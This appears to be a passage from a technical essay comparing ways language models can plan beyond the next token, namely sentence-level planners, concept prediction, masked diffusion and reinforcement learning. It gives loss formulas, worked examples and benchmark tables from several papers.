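A separate planner can supply information about later sentences without replacing next-token prediction. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) built one for the smallest GPT-2 model. They encoded the sentences from 285,310 Wikipedia articles as vectors and grouped similar vectors into clusters. Each cluster stands for a kind of sentence, which they call an "abstract writing action". One cluster might contain sentences about where someone was born, and another might contain sentences about prizes.

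At the start of each sentence, the planner reads the vectors of the earlier sentences and predicts the clusters of up to ten upcoming sentences, one after another. Because it assigns a probability to each cluster, it doesn't have to average different continuations. The program samples several plans, and two small transformers combine them into one vector. The program adds this vector to the embedding of every token in the next sentence. GPT-2 then predicts the tokens as usual, so the system still has exact probabilities.

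| Sentences planned ahead | Plans used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same action every time) | – | 26.67 |
| 1 | Most likely action | 25.54 |
| 5 | 1 sampled plan | 25.88 |
| 5 | 10 sampled plans | 25.35 |
| 10 | 10 sampled plans | 25.32 |

Planning a single sentence reduced loss by 0.043 per token, and the best longer plans reduced it by only another 0.009. Using a single sampled plan was worse than using the most likely next action, presumably because a wrong plan can worsen the language model's predictions. Ten plans give the model some information about how uncertain the future is.

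Mai and colleagues also compared the order of actions in generated articles with the order in real ones. Longer plans did not clearly improve the match, though the researchers consider this measure too noisy to be useful. The evidence therefore supports better next-token prediction but does not show that the articles are better organised.

An ideal next-token predictor would gain nothing from these plans, because the planner computes them from earlier text that the predictor could use directly. The plans can help only a limited model, by supplying what it fails to compute from that text. The planner adds both computation and a training signal about later sentences, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

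### Concepts made of four tokens

In 2026, researchers in Shanghai moved the prediction of larger units inside the language model. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, call their model ConceptLM. It works like this:

1. The model averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens to get a vector c, which the researchers call a concept.
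2. Extra layers read the concepts so far and predict the next one, ĉ.
3. The model adds ĉ to the hidden states from which it will predict the coming tokens.
4. The remaining layers predict one token at a time, as usual.

The predicted concept has to be a mixture of learned vectors. The model divides each concept into segments, and each segment has its own codebook, a list of 64 entries e₁ to e₆₄. The prediction for a segment is the weighted sum Σₙ wₙeₙ, with the weights w computed from the earlier concepts. Training combines two prediction losses with a third that keeps the codebooks close to the real concepts:

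L = L_next-token + L_next-concept + L_codebook

L_next-concept = average of ‖ĉ − c‖²

The squared error brings back the averaging problem. If two groups of tokens are equally likely to come next, the best ĉ is a blend of both. The blend does less harm here than in Meta's first model, because it is only a hint for predicting the next tokens.

A "concept" in ConceptLM need not match anything a person would call an idea. If each word is one token, "The bridge is unsafe because the cables have rusted" begins with the four-token groups "The bridge is unsafe" and "because the cables have". Adding "Today" at the start changes them to "Today the bridge is" and "unsafe because the cables". The GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM average the token vectors in each group before the first layer, so "dogs chase angry cats" and "cats chase angry dogs" would have the same concept, although they make different claims.

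ConceptLM's gains are modest. It averaged 45.1 percent on nine tasks, compared with 43.9 percent for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. But ContextLM, an earlier model that groups tokens in a similar way but does not explicitly predict concepts, scored 45.0 percent. After further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 9.6 billion tokens, the version with concept prediction averaged 47.6 percent on four benchmarks, and the ordinary version averaged 47.5 percent.

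Liu and colleagues also trained small models with different combinations of layers and losses:

| Extra layers | Losses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary layers | Next token | 40.1% |
| Two concept layers | Next token | 39.6% |
| Two concept layers | Next token and next concept | 39.5% |
| Two concept layers | All three | 40.3% |

The concept loss helped only together with the codebook loss, and the complete model beat two ordinary layers by just 0.2 points. It used less computation because the concept layers process a quarter as many positions.

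### Scaling up, and where the gains come from

Later in 2026, *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) described a much larger test, using a model with 8.9 billion weights trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The team based it on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and inserted eight concept layers in the middle. A concept is again the average of four hidden states, but these come from the sixteenth layer, so they can contain a good deal of context.

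The model reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3 percent of the training tokens, and finished the first stage of training with a loss 0.091 lower. The table compares their benchmark scores after that stage and after a second, shorter one:

| Benchmark | OLMo-3-7B, stage 1 | With concepts, stage 1 | OLMo-3-7B, stage 2 | With concepts, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 46.6 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
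| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.3 | 45.3 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Short Python tasks (HumanEval) | 27.1 | 31.4 | 49.3 | 45.6 |

Most of the average advantage disappeared in the second stage, and the result on HumanEval reversed. The team suggests that the second stage contained too little code.

OLMo-3-7B is also an easy baseline because the new model has about a quarter more weights. Differences in the training recipe may have contributed too, since the comparison uses the released version of OLMo-3. The team trained fairer baselines for the first 200 billion tokens. The concept model clearly beat an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. It nearly matched an ordinary 40-layer model with as many weights, while using 85 percent of the computation. So concepts appear to make better use of computation, but not to improve on what an ordinary model of the same size learns.

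Some of that efficiency comes from extra connections, unrelated to the concepts, that let each layer draw on the outputs of many earlier ones. In a version with about one billion weights, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032 with almost no overhead. In a version with about three billion, the concept model's loss was only 0.010 lower than that of an ordinary model given the same kind of connections. The connections probably account for more of the gain than the concepts do, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the model sizes differ. Even the 0.010 combines the effect of the concept loss with that of three additional layers. For comparison, adding multi-token prediction to the ordinary model lowered its loss by 0.007 and required about 16 percent more computation.

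The best evidence that the model uses its concepts comes from an experiment on adapting it to new subjects. The team froze the token layers and trained only the codebooks and the parts that predict concepts, which total 17 million weights. The average score on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 34.8 percent, so changing the predicted concepts can change what the model writes. But the training may have turned the concept vectors into a general adjustment towards mathematical text. A more specific test would replace one predicted concept with another from a different text and check whether the next few words change to match the new concept's meaning.

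## Generating or rewarding a whole passage at once

Concept models still generate one sentence, or one group of tokens, after another. Text diffusion instead drafts all the tokens of a passage together, then completes or revises the draft over several rounds. Reinforcement learning keeps left-to-right generation, but it is the only one of the three that changes what training scores, because it scores the finished answer.

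### Filling in blanks

Meta's sentence models added random noise to vectors. Masked diffusion, the most common form for text, replaces tokens with blanks. Take the eight-token sentence "The old bridge is closed because it cracked". During training, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and blanks each token with probability t. If t is 0.5, the model might receive

The □ bridge is □ because □ □

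and have to predict the four missing tokens. Each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model with eight billion weights this way, using the loss

L = −average of (1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the text with blanks)

where the sum runs over the blanks. If the model gives "old" a probability of 0.10, "closed" 0.40, "it" 0.80 and "cracked" 0.05, the negative logarithms add up to 6.44, and dividing by t gives 12.9. The division makes up for the smaller number of terms when a text has few blanks.

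To write a sentence, the program starts with blanks only. The model predicts all of them, the program keeps the most confident predictions, and the model runs again on the result. With two tokens kept per round, the process might look like this:

| Round | Text the model receives | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | The, is |
| 2 | The □ □ is □ □ □ □ | bridge, because |
| 3 | The □ bridge is □ because □ □ | closed, it |
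| 4 | The □ bridge is closed because it □ | old, cracked |

In another run, the program might keep "cracked" before it keeps "closed". The model would then choose the middle of the sentence to suit an ending already in place.

### The same loss in many orders

The diffusion loss is still a cross-entropy over tokens. The chain rule can factor a sentence's probability in any order, including from the last word to the first. For a passage of eight tokens, the diffusion loss equals the average of the token-by-token loss over all 40,320 possible orders. A perfect predictor gets the same total in every order, so the lowest possible loss is the same as in next-token training. Diffusion changes the context of each prediction, but the loss still scores predictions against the exact tokens in the text, so it penalizes "shut" where the text has "closed".

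But the new contexts can make a plan easier to learn. In the star graph whose correct path is 7 8 1 14 6, a next-token model has to work three steps back from the goal to predict 8. A diffusion model sometimes receives 7 □ 1 14 6, where it can find 8 by working one step back from 1, and sometimes 7 □ □ 14 6, where it has to work two steps back from 14. Frydenlund found that next-token models needed easier versions of the same problem, and these contexts provide them.

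### Results on planning puzzles

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a similar path-finding task with one false branch. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on 50,000 examples that required looking between zero and five nodes ahead. The next-token model learned only the cases that required looking zero or one node ahead, while the diffusion model solved all the cases. They also blanked the hard node and everything after it, so that the diffusion model had the same information as the next-token model. The diffusion model still learned that node more easily, so practice on the easier versions had apparently carried over.

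Next-token models of up to 1.5 billion weights could not learn all the cases from the same number of examples. But a LLaMA model with seven billion weights solved every case when it was fine-tuned after ordinary pretraining. The failure is therefore specific to small models trained from scratch on little data, rather than to next-token prediction in general.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in two studies. Ye and colleagues used a version of diffusion that gives extra weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a next-token model with 42 million parameters to a hybrid diffusion model with 6 million.

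| Study | Puzzle | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Countdown | 45.8 | 91.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | Sudoku | 20.7 | 100 |
| *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* | Easy Sudoku | 9.7, or 87.2 with a learned order | 94.7 |
| *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* | Hard Sudoku | 32.6 with a learned order | 70.7 |

Much of the advantage in Sudoku comes from the order in which squares are filled. A person starts with squares whose digits are already determined, whereas an ordinary next-token model has to start at the top left. Letting the next-token model learn which square to fill next closed most of the gap on easy puzzles, but not on hard ones.

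The advantage of masked diffusion may also shrink in larger models. *LaDiR* (2025) reports that its method, which applies diffusion to latent vectors, did more than 25 percent better at Countdown than a fine-tuned LLaMA model with eight billion weights and more than 20 percent better than a fine-tuned masked diffusion model of the same size. The masked model's lead over LLaMA therefore seems to have been small.

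### Blanks that depend on each other

Filling several blanks in one round brings back the "New Angeles" problem, because the program fills each blank independently of the others. Filling one blank at a time avoids this but loses the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) describes a compromise in which Google DeepMind fine-tuned the autoregressive model Gemma 4 to write blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 rounds each. A block starts as random tokens instead of blanks, and the model can replace any of them until the block is finished. In each round, the program accepts tokens from the most certain to the least, and stops once their combined uncertainty (entropy) exceeds 0.1. If a city in the text is equally likely to be New York or Los Angeles, each word of its name has an uncertainty of 0.69. The program therefore accepts at most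 one of the two words, and the model can choose the other to match in the next round.

The finished model can also write from left to right, which allows a comparison using the same weights:

| Test | Diffusion | Same weights, left to right | Original Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
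| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Writing in parallel was about seven times as fast as writing left to right, but less accurate. Part of the accuracy gap may come from length, since the left-to-right answers were about 30 percent longer and had more room for reasoning. The team also attributes the gap to the short diffusion training and its decision to optimise for speed.

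One of the report's examples shows drafting revise earlier text in light of later text, which left-to-right writing cannot do. The prompt asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the steps, reached −25 and had to correct itself. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but changed the answer to −15 and then to −25 as the reasoning took shape further down the block. This took five rounds. The team picked this example, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

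The number of rounds also depends on the task, from about 9 on grade-school mathematics to 17 on competitive programming. This partly answers LeCun's objection that a model spends the same computation on every token. But DiffusionGemma cannot revise a block once it has moved on to the next, so it can rework an opening to fit an ending only if both are in the same 256-token block. The ability to revise also does not make it good at puzzles by itself. It solved no Sudokus before the team fine-tuned it on them, and 84 percent afterward.

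### Diffusion on general text

Nie and colleagues' base model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024. The models differed in training data and other respects, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a model can learn language well without predicting text from left to right.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a much smaller but more closely matched experiment, which trained one model of each type on the same children's stories. Of the autoregressive model's stories, 99.8 percent began with the word "Once", while 93 percent of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. Some of that variety was a fault, as in one story that reached "Once upon a time" only after two lines of dialogue. The diffusion model also made more grammatical mistakes. It had about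 a third more weights, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) notes that most language models are still autoregressive. The best diffusion models now compete with fast commercial models. Inception reports in *Diffusion at Scale* that its Mercury 3 model, released in October 2026, matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while writing more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI and Anthropic built those two models for speed, and they are not the companies' strongest.

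After instruction tuning, the model from Nie and colleagues fell well behind Qwen2.5, averaging 67.1 against 77.1. They attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had received.

### Rewarding a finished answer

Suppose people begin a certain kind of algebra solution with "Expand" 60 percent of the time and "Factor" 40 percent of the time. The model reaches the right answer 20 percent of the time when it expands and 80 percent of the time when it factors. To minimize next-token loss, it must still give the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, regardless of how often each leads to the right answer. In a 500-token solution, this choice is also only one of 500 terms in the loss.

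In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers y to a prompt x, and each answer gets a score r(y), such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training tries to raise the expected score:

J = Σ p(y | x) r(y)

The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. The gradient of J is therefore

∇J = average of (r(y) − b) Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

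over answers that the model has written itself. Here b is a baseline, usually the average score, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The factor r(y) − b is the same for every token, so one score reaches all 500 of them, including the first.

In the algebra example, the average score starts at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Training raises the probability of each token in a correct answer with a weight of 0.56, and lowers the probability of each token in a wrong answer with a weight of 0.44. Answers that begin with "Factor" have an average weight of +0.36 and those that begin with "Expand" have −0.24, so training shifts the model towards "Factor". If a comma is equally common in right and wrong answers, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over many answers.

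In reinforcement learning, the model also continues from the text it has written. If it writes "Expand", it must finish the solution from there. Unlike next-token training, reinforcement learning therefore rewards an opening that makes the rest easier to write. A score for the whole answer can also give paraphrases equal credit. If all eight ways of writing that the bridge is unsafe get the same score, training does not favour any one wording.

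But a single score provides very little information about 500 tokens. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, r(y) − b is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so it must already succeed some of the time in order to improve. On a star graph, the score gives no partial credit for working one or two steps back from the goal, and next-token training has the same obstacle. Reinforcement learning could more easily encourage the model to write out the search before it answers, but that would be explicit planning rather than planning in hidden states.

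### Planning before and after further training

Instruction tuning is easy to confuse with reinforcement learning because developers often apply both before releasing a chatbot. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations, usually with teacher forcing and the ordinary next-token loss.

Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards a new rhyme generally changed the probabilities of words in the middle of the line more in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Steering was also more effective in tuned models on questions that either of two nouns could answer. They suggest that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, may boost planning.

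They did not test the stages of post-training separately, so the gain could come from either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. If it came from instruction tuning, it came from more next-token training on different text. All their rhyming measures also rise and fall together, so tuned models might score higher only because they are more likely to treat the first line as a request for a rhyme. Tuning doesn't always help, either. Hanna and Ameisen found that it made most Qwen-3 models worse at choosing "an".

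The DiffusionGemma team measured its model before and after reinforcement learning. The average score on science and programming questions rose by about 10 points, and the model went from writing 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. Before the training, when limited to 48 rounds per block, the model would often begin a sound argument and then get stuck repeating the same tokens. Afterwards it rarely did. One would expect practice on its own drafts to correct this kind of failure. However, the same stage also trained the model to reach the results of its slower drafts in fewer rounds, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The tests also measured only the model's answers, not its plans.

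A direct test would apply the regeneration method to versions of one model saved after pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It would have to compare only rhyming couplets, so that an improvement in rhyming isn't mistaken for an improvement in planning.

### Are current systems next-token predictors?

The phrase describes how most chatbots write and how developers first train them, but not what their probabilities mean after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of "Factor" from 0.4 to 0.95, the model has become worse at predicting how people begin their solutions and better at solving the problem. The new probability reflects what has led to high scores. Arguments about what next-token training can teach therefore apply to base models, but only partly to the chatbots built from them.
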